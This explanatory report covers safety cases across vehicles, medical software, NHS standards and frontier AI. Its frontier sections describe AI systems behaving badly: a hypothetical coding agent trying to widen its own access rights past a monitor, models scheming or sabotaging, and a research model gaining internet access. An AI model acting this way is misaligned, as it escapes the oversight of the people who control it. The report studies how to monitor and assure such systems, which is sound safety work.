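A fleet can have a good crash record and still show a dangerous weakness. Suppose several robotaxis drive into a stretch of motorway closed for roadworks, and one tries to get around police cars holding back traffic. There are no collisions or injuries, but the authority still has to decide whether to restrict the service.

The company might answer that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per kilometre than human drivers. That would be good evidence for a claim about average safety but weak evidence that the cars recognise a closed motorway, because closures make up a tiny share of the distance driven and a car can drive into one without hurting anybody.

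Under the UN regulations, thresholds based on injuries and towing would also miss these events, but the manufacturer would have to report them as failures to obey traffic rules. A safety case could do better by including a separate claim that the cars stay out of closed roads, and a trigger that suspends motorway driving the first time a car enters a closure without a good reason. City service could continue if the case showed that it did not depend on that claim.

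The safety case should also state what would allow motorway driving to resume. The company could stage 500 closures with different arrangements of cones, signs and police cars. If its cars obeyed all of them, it could claim with 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than 0.6% of closures like those in the test. The regulator would then have to decide whether that risk to road workers was acceptable.

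## Safety cases and pre-agreed changes for medical software

Medical regulators began asking for safety cases well before the UN's vehicle regulators did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed them for infusion pumps in 2010, and it now lets makers of AI-enabled devices agree changes with it in advance. For most software that influences patient care, England expects one safety case from the maker and another from each hospital that uses it, but nobody checks centrally whether these cases exist.

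### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, guidance that FDA drafted in April 2010 and completed in December 2014, lists the most commonly reported problems: software error messages, mistakes in use, broken components, battery failures, alarm failures, and delivery of too much or too little fluid. Manufacturers sometimes gave the cause as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these cases to faults that engineers could have corrected during design.

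Makers of these pumps use a procedure called 510(k), in which they show that a new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. This is simple when the two pumps are nearly identical, but FDA expected most new pumps to differ in software, materials or design, so its reviewers had to judge whether the differences mattered. It recommended that makers present their evidence as a safety assurance case, arguing that the pump adequately deals with the hazards of its intended use in its intended setting.

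FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement supporting the new paperwork, lists the hazards a pump's safety case must cover where they apply: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological, chemical and use hazards. The evidence includes a hazard analysis, performance tests, and information about labels, alarms and safety controls. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that each newly developed pump needs its own case, and that a maker modifying an older pump must write a case if the pump doesn't have one.

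Suppose a nurse means to set a pump to 5 millilitres an hour and enters 50. The maker claims that the pump will not deliver ten times the intended dose, because it stores a list of drugs with a maximum rate for each and blocks anything higher. Tests show that the block works, but it doesn't cover drugs that the hospital never added to the list. FDA counts the user, the network and the surroundings as part of the pump system, so the maker has to address this gap too, perhaps by having the pump require a second confirmation for unlisted drugs.

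In August 2010, four months after the draft guidance appeared, an FDA branch chief judged the first infusion pump assurance cases inadequate, according to Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). FDA ran a beta test of assurance cases before it completed the guidance, so makers had only a draft to work from for more than four years. The final version isn't binding either, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law.

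There is little public evidence on how later safety cases fared. Even if pump failures clearly fell, it would be hard to credit the safety cases, because the same guidance covers inspections of manufacturers before clearance and surveillance of pumps in use.

### Agreeing changes in advance

A pump maker that significantly changes its software normally has to make a new submission to FDA. That is slow for devices that use machine learning, which makers may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. FDA explains that, under this section, a significant change does not need a new submission if it is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that FDA authorised along with the device.

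The current guidance for AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and replaced an edition of December 2024. A separate draft extends the idea to all devices. A plan has three parts:

| Part | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the performance it should reach, and whether it will happen automatically or by hand, everywhere or only at some sites |
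| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set beforehand, and release the update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls those risks, and what happens when several changes combine |

In a January 2025 webinar on the guidance, FDA staff advised makers to propose only a few specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include improving performance by retraining on the same kind of data, accepting the same signal from a new source, and using the device in a subgroup of the original patients for whom data were previously scarce. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Plans are optional, and if a maker and FDA can't agree on one, FDA may authorise the device without it.

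The plan has much of the structure of an assurance case, although FDA doesn't call it one. FDA staff recommend a table that links every change to its data practices, retraining, tests and release procedure, so a reviewer can quickly find a change that nobody has arranged to test. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer then has to explain why the tests are enough.

### One retraining, step by step

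FDA's example is an imaging system that doctors use with a drug. Its software highlights possible cancerous lesions in real time. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to find lesions faster, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real lesions it highlights) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it does not highlight) stay above set levels.

The example gives no levels, so suppose the maker must show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 88%, using 400 known lesions that it kept out of training. The new version has to find at least 363 of them. The maker collects images as the protocol prescribes, retrains the model and runs the test. The new version finds 366 lesions, meets the specificity criterion and works 20% faster. The maker records the results in its quality system, updates the labelling and releases the new version without asking FDA.

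Other changes to the same device would have different results. The first and last rows below are FDA's scenarios:

| Change | Does it follow the plan? | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model is 20% faster and meets the criteria | Yes | No |
| Retrained model is 40% faster but finds only 360 lesions | No, it misses a criterion | Probably |
| Retrained model finds 366 lesions, but the maker swapped in easier test images | No, the maker changed the method | Probably |
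| New version for a different dose of the imaging drug | No, the plan does not mention it | Yes |

In the second row, the maker could also keep the old version and try again, which is a weakness if every attempt is tested on the same 400 lesions. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If ten such versions had independent results, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each one.

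A real update to Fibresolve followed a similar process. The software helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the maker retrained the software under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one in each subgroup of patients.

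The overall targets stay fixed however many updates follow, so they guard against gradual drift. The subgroup check is weaker because it compares each update with the previous version, so results in women could decline steadily while better results in men hide the decline. FDA's advice for the impact assessment avoids this problem by comparing each modified version with the unmodified device. Section 515C similarly requires that any other device using the first one as its 510(k) comparison be compared with the version before any changes under the plan.

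FDA has not yet settled how to handle language models that judge updates to medical software. For example, a maker might generate fifty candidate updates and have a second model pick the best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA would require them to be independent, as human adjudicators must be, and asks how to evaluate a supervisory agent that is itself a machine. The article proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected by a model. This seems a sensible minimum, since a judge that shares a blind spot with the device will rate updates with that blind spot more highly.

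### Few makers have a plan

Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Use may be growing. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, counts 30 plans among 295 clearances in 2025, about 10%, though the two counts may not cover the same devices.

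Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible missed opportunity and could not identify the barriers. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before the device goes on sale.

They also looked for four elements in each plan: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Only 72% of the plans reported all four, so the plans for about a dozen devices left out at least one. Hospitals therefore can't always find out what a maker is allowed to change. The EU AI Act's exception for changes determined in advance is vaguer still. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the provider's description must be.

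A plan also doesn't address a model that gets worse without being changed, for example because hospitals buy new scanners or start to treat older patients. FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that the agency's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. An audit template therefore has to pair the list of permitted changes with a monitoring trigger based on performance in use.

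### Two safety cases for one product

England has separate clinical risk management standards for the makers of health IT systems (DCB0129) and for the organisations that use them, such as hospitals (DCB0160). DCB stands for the Data Coordination Board, which published the standards. They date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

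The maker and the hospital each keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt a patient and what controls are in place. Each also writes a clinical safety case report, summarising the evidence and arguing that the product is acceptably safe. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, oversees the work. The maker needs only one safety case per product, but every hospital needs its own (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*).

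For example, a company sells software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. The company's hazard log includes late warnings, and its evidence that it has controlled this hazard is a test in which the software sent every warning within a minute. At one hospital, the warnings go to a tablet at the nurses' station, which is often empty at night. The company could not have known this, and its test is still accurate. Only the hospital can identify and deal with the hazard, perhaps by sending the warnings to the nurses' phones.

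### Mandatory, more or less

According to the review document that NHS England published for a consultation in 2026, health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" both standards. This means they have to take the standards into account and would normally need a good reason to depart from them. That duty is weaker than the one described in two other NHS documents. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* calls compliance mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that it is legally required.

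Parliament has since created stronger powers. A change effective 7 July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another, effective 5 February 2026, made it possible to bind IT suppliers directly. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions of the standards, but they do not alter the duty under the 2018 versions. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises the standards.

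Organisations under the weaker duty must still have regard to the standards. One organisation told Oskrochi and colleagues that it did not ask for the maker's documents when buying software, because suppliers should provide them by default, and that it did not record whether they had. It's hard to see how this met the duty.

### What hospitals had on file

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital tools they used and how many had each safety case. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 deployments. The same product counts once for every organisation that uses it, because each needs its own safety case. Not everyone answered every question, so the shares below come from between 8,536 and 9,292 deployments and don't add up to exactly 100%:

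| Safety case reports on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Maker's and hospital's | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The median organisation had both reports for about a quarter of its tools. Thirteen organisations reported having both for every tool they used, and sixteen had no safety case for any tool.

The headline figure of "more than 10,000" tools without documented assurance is an extrapolation. The organisations that answered all the questions reported 5,982, and Oskrochi and colleagues applied roughly the same share to the rest. The answers were self-reported, and a missing document does not prove that a tool is dangerous or that nobody assessed it. The survey did not measure how risky each tool was, and because the standards also cover clerical software, some of the undocumented tools may pose little risk of harm.

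Other limits suggest the true position is worse. The number of tools per hospital trust ranged from 3 to 1,115, partly because organisations disagreed about what counted. One included only its "five core" patient-record systems. An organisation that defines the scope narrowly will have fewer gaps to report, and can reach 100% without writing any new safety cases. Another 60 organisations did not reply or gave no figures, some because they had no central list of their clinical systems.

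Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reports either. They mention safety cases that were barely altered templates, had not been updated when the system changed, or came from another hospital and had not been adapted to local conditions. The Nimrod inquiry had criticised the same kind of paperwork in military aviation. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, so some may not recognise a poor argument.

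Some trusts said they would assess older systems only after a serious incident or at the next upgrade. In an advisory statement, a council of safety officers had argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. That is reasonable for faults that people notice. But an error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke, affected at least 260,000 people. It went undiscovered from 2009 to 2016 because the results looked plausible and doctors had no reason to question them.

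### Why checking matters more than the wording

FDA only recommends safety cases, but a pump maker can't sell its product until an FDA reviewer has read the submission, so leaving out the safety case risks a delay or a refusal. England's requirement is stronger on paper, but a hospital can start using a new tool without either report, usually without consequences. Oskrochi and colleagues found no central mechanism for monitoring compliance.

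The comparison is imperfect, because nobody has published a matching compliance figure for American pumps and FDA has far fewer products to review. England also has an exception in one assessment scheme for suppliers, where NHS England's own safety group reviews the maker's plan, hazard log and safety case report before it authorises release, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. So central review of the maker's half is possible, at least for some products.

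The hospital's half is harder because of the workload. The average trust in the survey used 107 tools. If a proper assessment took five working days, the trust would need 535 working days, more than two clinicians could work in a year, not counting updates. The eleven focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 widely supported risk-based tiers, and such tiers seem the only realistic way to make the duty enforceable. A trust could start with the tools that influence drug doses, diagnoses and emergency care, and write a page or two on the rest.

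An inspector could check a trust inexpensively by picking ten tools at random from its list and asking for both reports. If 30% of the tools had gaps, this would find at least one gap 97% of the time. The inspector should also compare the list with the trust's software invoices, because the easiest way to pass is to leave tools off the list. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central, preferably public database of makers' reports, which would show hospitals within minutes whether a product has one. They also want a check on quality, without which a stricter law could produce more copied templates.

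The focus groups called for clearer consequences for non-compliance and named AI as a gap in the standards. A revision could borrow FDA's change plans for AI but would have to give hospitals a bigger role. Under the American system, the maker and the regulator agree on the changes, and hospitals may hear about them only afterwards. Of the plans that Eglovitch describes as having a notification method, 70% used changes to labels or instructions and only 30% used direct correspondence. Under DCB0160, hospitals are expected to reassess their risks when a product changes, and they can do so only if they are told in time.

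Suppose the company that sells the deterioration software retrains it under an agreed plan. The software now detects 90% of deteriorating patients, up from 80%, and passes every test. On one ward, however, warnings rise from four a night to twelve, and the two nurses on duty begin to ignore them. The company's safety case has improved, but the hospital's claim that a nurse responds within 15 minutes is no longer true. The plan should also limit the number of warnings and give hospitals, say, four weeks' notice of changes. The hospital's safety case should state how many warnings its night staff can handle, and the hospital should reopen the case if warnings exceed that number.

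## Safety cases for frontier models and their outside review

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build, such as the models behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Developers often discover what such a model can do only after they have trained it. Some have begun to write safety cases to justify to themselves, and increasingly to regulators, the decision to let people use it.

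Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases now feature in the safety policies of leading frontier developers. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means. Defining this claim caused problems for one of the best-known frontier safety cases.

### Claims tied to live measurements

A safety case written before release goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. The continuous-evolution pattern from CSIRO handles this by renewing the affected claims after each change. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a more automatic method, the dynamic safety case, and demonstrated it on a template about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the method, the developer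 links claims to the system's current state and to live measurements, and software helps revise the argument when either changes.

The measurements are safety performance indicators, which aviation has long used, according to *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024). UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, made them part of the safety case. An indicator consists of a measured quantity, a limit, and the claim to which the limit applies. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under the standard, a breach of the limit means the claim is false. A claim can also be false while its indicator is within its limit.

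Suppose an AI company lets its programmers use a coding agent. It claims that the agent completes an unauthorised action, such as widening its own access rights, in fewer than one task in a million. Two claims support this:

- The agent attempts such an action in fewer than one task in 50,000. Reviewers found no attempts in 150,000 tasks, which is just enough to support the claim with 95% confidence.
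- A monitoring program blocks at least 95% of attempts.

Multiplying the two figures gives 1/50,000 × 0.05, or one in a million. The indicator for the second claim is the number of misses in a weekly test, in which staff run 200 simulated attempts past the monitor. The limit is 15 misses. A monitor that only just meets the claim would exceed that limit less than one week in twenty.

One week the monitor misses 24 attempts, or 12%. The software marks the claim about the monitor as doubtful, then follows the link upwards and marks the top claim as doubtful too. If 12% is the true rate, up to 2.4 tasks in a million could end in an unauthorised action, more than twice the limit. The claim that the agent can't reach customer data is unchanged because it rests on network restrictions. Under a response set in advance in the safety case, a person must approve every change to access rights until the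 monitor has passed two weekly tests.

A breach at a lower level of the argument does not always make the top claim false. If the company had good evidence that the agent attempted an unauthorised action in only one task in 200,000, a miss rate of 12% would still mean only 0.6 missed attempts per million tasks. Ratiu and colleagues make the same point about cars, where safety margins stop many small faults from becoming accidents, but they still want someone to find the cause of every breach.

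In this example, the engineers find that an update has changed how the agent writes its commands. This also casts doubt on the first claim, because all 150,000 tasks came from the old version. The software would detect this only if each piece of evidence carried a version number. UL 4600 requires manufacturers to record which configuration each indicator's data came from.

Ratiu and colleagues also suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If an engineer finds an unauthorised change by chance while every indicator is within its limit, the indicators have a gap. A template should treat such a discovery as a separate trigger, even if the change did no damage.

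### Putting a number on doubt

Marking a claim as doubtful is crude, since 16 misses and 100 misses get the same mark. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, they calculate:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

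disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and Heinemann's example is software that recognises traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then raised the uncertainty by hand, because the formula does not account for the quality of the test data.

Adding new observations to the old ones would make the alarm slow to react. If the software missed 30 of the next 100 cones, its overall success rate would fall only from 95.7% to 94.6%. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that raises confidence gradually while an indicator stays within its limit and moves belief to disbelief as soon as the indicator violates it. They acknowledge that this departs from standard probability theory in order to react faster. The result is useful as an alarm, but not as an estimate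 of the probability that the system is safe. They demonstrated the method only in a driving simulator.

Confidence in the supporting claims also has to be combined into confidence in the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses two ways of doing this. One adds up the doubts in the supporting claims, and the other multiplies the confidences. Suppose a top claim needs three others, held with 98%, 95% and 99% confidence. The doubts add up to 8%, which leaves 92% confidence in the top claim, and multiplication also gives about 92%. If a breach cuts confidence in the second claim to 60%, confidence in the top claim falls to 57% by addition and 58% by multiplication.

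Both methods assume that the supporting claims are independent and all necessary, so every extra claim lowers the score. A developer that adds a fourth claim about a newly discovered hazard, with 95% confidence, gets a lower score than one that never looked for the hazard. An auditor who used the score to compare developers would therefore reward less thorough developers. It is safer to compare a case with its own earlier versions and ask why the score changed.

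### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Broadly, the argument is that scheming on that scale takes certain abilities, and the model did poorly on tests of them.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this case from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers came from a volunteer-style AI governance taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They first read the paper separately and listed their doubts. Then they checked the logic step by step,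 worked out their own routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that they are right.

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram concerns "AI model X in deployment Y". These placeholders suit a template, but the published case never defined them properly. The reviewers could not tell whether X meant the bare model or the model with its tools, memory and monitors, or whether Y, an "internal deployment", meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They wrote their own description of the system, with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. Those tests could miss knowledge or abilities that the system gains from memory and tools.

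The reviewers also found no risk target. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, and elsewhere the company had said that society should set the threshold. The reviewers had to adopt their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a target probability, they could not say how much evidence would have been enough.

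*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a later example with a much more definite top claim, that the probability of a company's coding agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months, including after any updates, is below 1 in 10,000. The safety case is unfinished, and it argues only that someone could show the agent is safe once the controls and evidence exist. To support the top claim from experience alone, with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 quarters (7,500 years) without such harm, so nearly all the support has to come from the argument and the controls.

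The third gap concerned re-evaluation. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but it did not tie this period to anything measurable. Meanwhile, the company was working to improve planning and other useful skills that a model could also use for scheming. Barrett and colleagues want developers to name the events that would require them to reopen a case, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, wider deployment or news of a new threat. They also want developers to state the limits of a case by model version, deployment and capability. For a case based on inability, the limit on test scores should be well below the level at which the argument fails, so that the developer has time to write a different argument.

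The reviewers also disputed a supporting claim, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The Knight Capital example is weak because the loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike example is enough to show that the claim, as worded, was too broad. The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on such tasks, and weak support to the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use.

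Some of the criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for one or published it as research. Bloomfield also helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used, and some of the faults they list are departures from its conventions. But the missing definitions would be a problem under any method.

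DeepMind clarified the top claim's intended meaning before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as a first response and recommend several rounds of challenge and reply.

Many of the main problems were visible on the first reading. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending months on the rest. An audit template should therefore include a completeness check lasting a few days, at which the assessor may send the case back, before the full review.

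### What companies promise to monitor

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks, rather than a safety case for each model. In December 2025 SaferAI released *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations, reasons and suggestions for each of the 780 scores. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed to both this study and the DeepMind review, so the two are not entirely independent.

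Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Under the benchmark used for the scores, each framework would become a set of monitoring triggers. A company names one indicator of risk and one of how well its safeguards work, and links them with an if-then rule. For example, if a model solves 30% of a set of difficult hacking problems, the safeguards must block 99% of harmful requests in testing. If the company can't reach 99%, it pauses.

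The frameworks fell well short of this. The median score for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring, was 21%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so even a company with clear thresholds could not show that it had set them at the right level. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If a company only "may consider" a step once a trigger is met, an auditor cannot determine whether it should have taken that step.

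Stelling and colleagues found framework revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Companies did not always log changes publicly, so outsiders could not easily tell sensible adjustments from weakened commitments. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

The scores measure whether a written commitment exists, so a company with a long policy that nobody follows might score higher than one with excellent monitoring and a short policy. But a regulator can only hold a company to what it has written down. California's law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies another reason to keep the wording vague.

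### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more than companies promised in most of those frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and is separate from the duties for high-risk systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined.

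A signatory must send the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it places a model on the market. The report must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to proceed.

The company has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives examples of such grounds:

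- One of the conditions named in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities have changed materially, for instance through further training or access to new tools.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred.
- New findings have cast doubt on the earlier tests.

If the company causes the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

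Suppose a company justifies releasing a model on the grounds that it solves only 10% of a set of hacking problems, and says that justification fails at 25%. Six months later, the company wants to give the model a tool for running code, so it first has to test the model with the tool. If the model scores 28%, the company needs a new justification, probably based on safeguards instead of the model's inability to solve the problems.

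Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is the same as for most breaches of the high-risk duties.

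Set beside an assurance-case template, the code looks like this:

| Part of a safety case | What the code requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | The company writes the acceptance criteria |
| Argument | A detailed justification | Its structure, and how each claim connects to evidence |
| Evidence | Test results, a description of safeguards and, with exceptions, outside evaluation | How much is enough |
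| Monitoring triggers | Conditions that would end the justification, plus the grounds for an update | Most numerical limits |
| Review hook | The AI Office receives the report and can test the model | Nobody has to approve the report before release |

This is very close to a safety case, closer than anything the Act requires for high-risk systems, because the company must write down its reasoning and say what would invalidate it. A company could satisfy the code by submitting a proper safety case, which the AI Office would find easier to check. The largest remaining difference is that a carmaker must wait for an authority to accept its case, whereas an AI company can launch its model the same day it submits its report.

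Timing leaves another gap, because a company's own staff may use a model for months before it reaches the market. DeepMind's safety case addressed that kind of use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices align with the code and with Californian law, partly closes this gap. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. Its template entry would need to specify those cases.

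### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI has since made internal use a separate stage. On 20 September 2026, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Eight days later, with the pause still in place, it published the post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

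By November it had gone further. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The main danger differs between the stages, so the top claim should too:

| Stage | OpenAI's main safeguards | A claim that an assessor could test |
|---|---|---|
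| Research | Containment in isolated environments | The model cannot reach the internet during training |
| Staff use | Alignment tests and close monitoring | The monitor catches at least 95% of unauthorised actions |
| Release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale | Safeguards block at least 99% of harmful requests in a set test |

The claims in the last column are illustrations. Separate cases are worth writing because evidence for one often doesn't support another. A perfect record in an isolated environment is weak evidence of how a model will behave with a programmer's access rights. Failures should still count in later cases. If a model escapes its environment during research, the company should have to explain in the next safety case why staff can still use it.

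Some of OpenAI's safeguards are specific enough to audit directly. For example, OpenAI says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An assessor could order twenty halts at random times, including nights and weekends, and measure each one. The assessor should also ask how long a person takes to decide to give the order, because that delay could easily be longer.

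Outside assessors can counter a company's temptation to approve its own safety case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names four for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, as well as the company's safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include a secure on-site workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest, a way to resolve disputes and rules on publication. The assessors will have far more access than DeepMind's reviewers had. The next step would be to give them the safety case itself and require the company to answer their objections before the model moves to the next stage.

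### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has already tried this kind of scrutiny at Anthropic. It reviewed Anthropic's published risk reports, which are looser than safety cases but contain similar claims about how much danger the company's models pose. Barrett and colleagues consider these reviews the closest work to their own, although they themselves had little contact with the developer they were reviewing.

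METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage in October 2025, and the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. A second review lets an outsider check whether the developer has dealt with earlier objections. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could not do this. They worked mainly from published papers, so they could find undefined terms and weak inferences but could not observe the company's oversight in practice.

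The finding also bore on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress accelerated by AI, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or merely expects it. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. The dates don't prove that METR's work prompted the announcement, but they show why an outsider should check the measurement behind such a threshold, since a company that underestimates its own acceleration will act too late even if it follows its policy exactly.

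The public could not check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement and on its independence from Anthropic, which granted it access.

Barrett and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise for confidential evidence, in which the developer says that the evidence exists, explains its role in the argument and shows it to trusted reviewers. For every redaction, an audit template could require the developer to name the claim the evidence supports and the outside reviewer who has seen it. For a model sold in the EU, that reviewer could be the AI Office, because it can demand the original.

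## Templates for claims about rights and fairness

Most safety cases so far concern crashes, overdoses, sabotage and other harms that people can recognise once they have happened. The EU's AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so an audit template for high-risk systems needs claims about discrimination, privacy and due process (a fair procedure for anyone subject to a decision). An assurance case can include such claims if it separates what evidence can show from what someone must decide.

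### Treating unfairness as a hazard

Suppose the benefits office adds a second tool, which flags applications that probably contain an error. The office withholds payment on a flagged application until a caseworker has checked it, which can take weeks. The office might claim that the tool treats applicants born abroad fairly, that it uses no more personal data than it needs, and that everyone whose payment is late gets a reason and a chance to reply.

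In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) apply safety engineering to claims about rights and fairness. They use a hazard analysis method that distinguishes losses, which the people concerned find unacceptable, from hazards, which could lead to a loss but have not yet done so. Losses can include loss of fairness as well as of money or reputation. Analysts then look for actions that create hazards, work out what might cause those actions, and write constraints to prevent them.

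This works well for due process. At the benefits office, the loss is that an eligible applicant can't pay the rent, and the hazardous action is leaving a flagged application unread. A suitable constraint is that the office must pay automatically if nobody has reviewed the application within ten working days. An auditor can check this in the payment logs.

Discrimination is harder to show than a fault that one test can reveal, such as a car braking too late. A single flagged applicant rarely proves it. Usually someone has to compare groups, and people disagree about which comparison matters. Rights also restrict trade-offs, so the office can't excuse unlawful treatment of one group by pointing out that everybody else gets paid faster.

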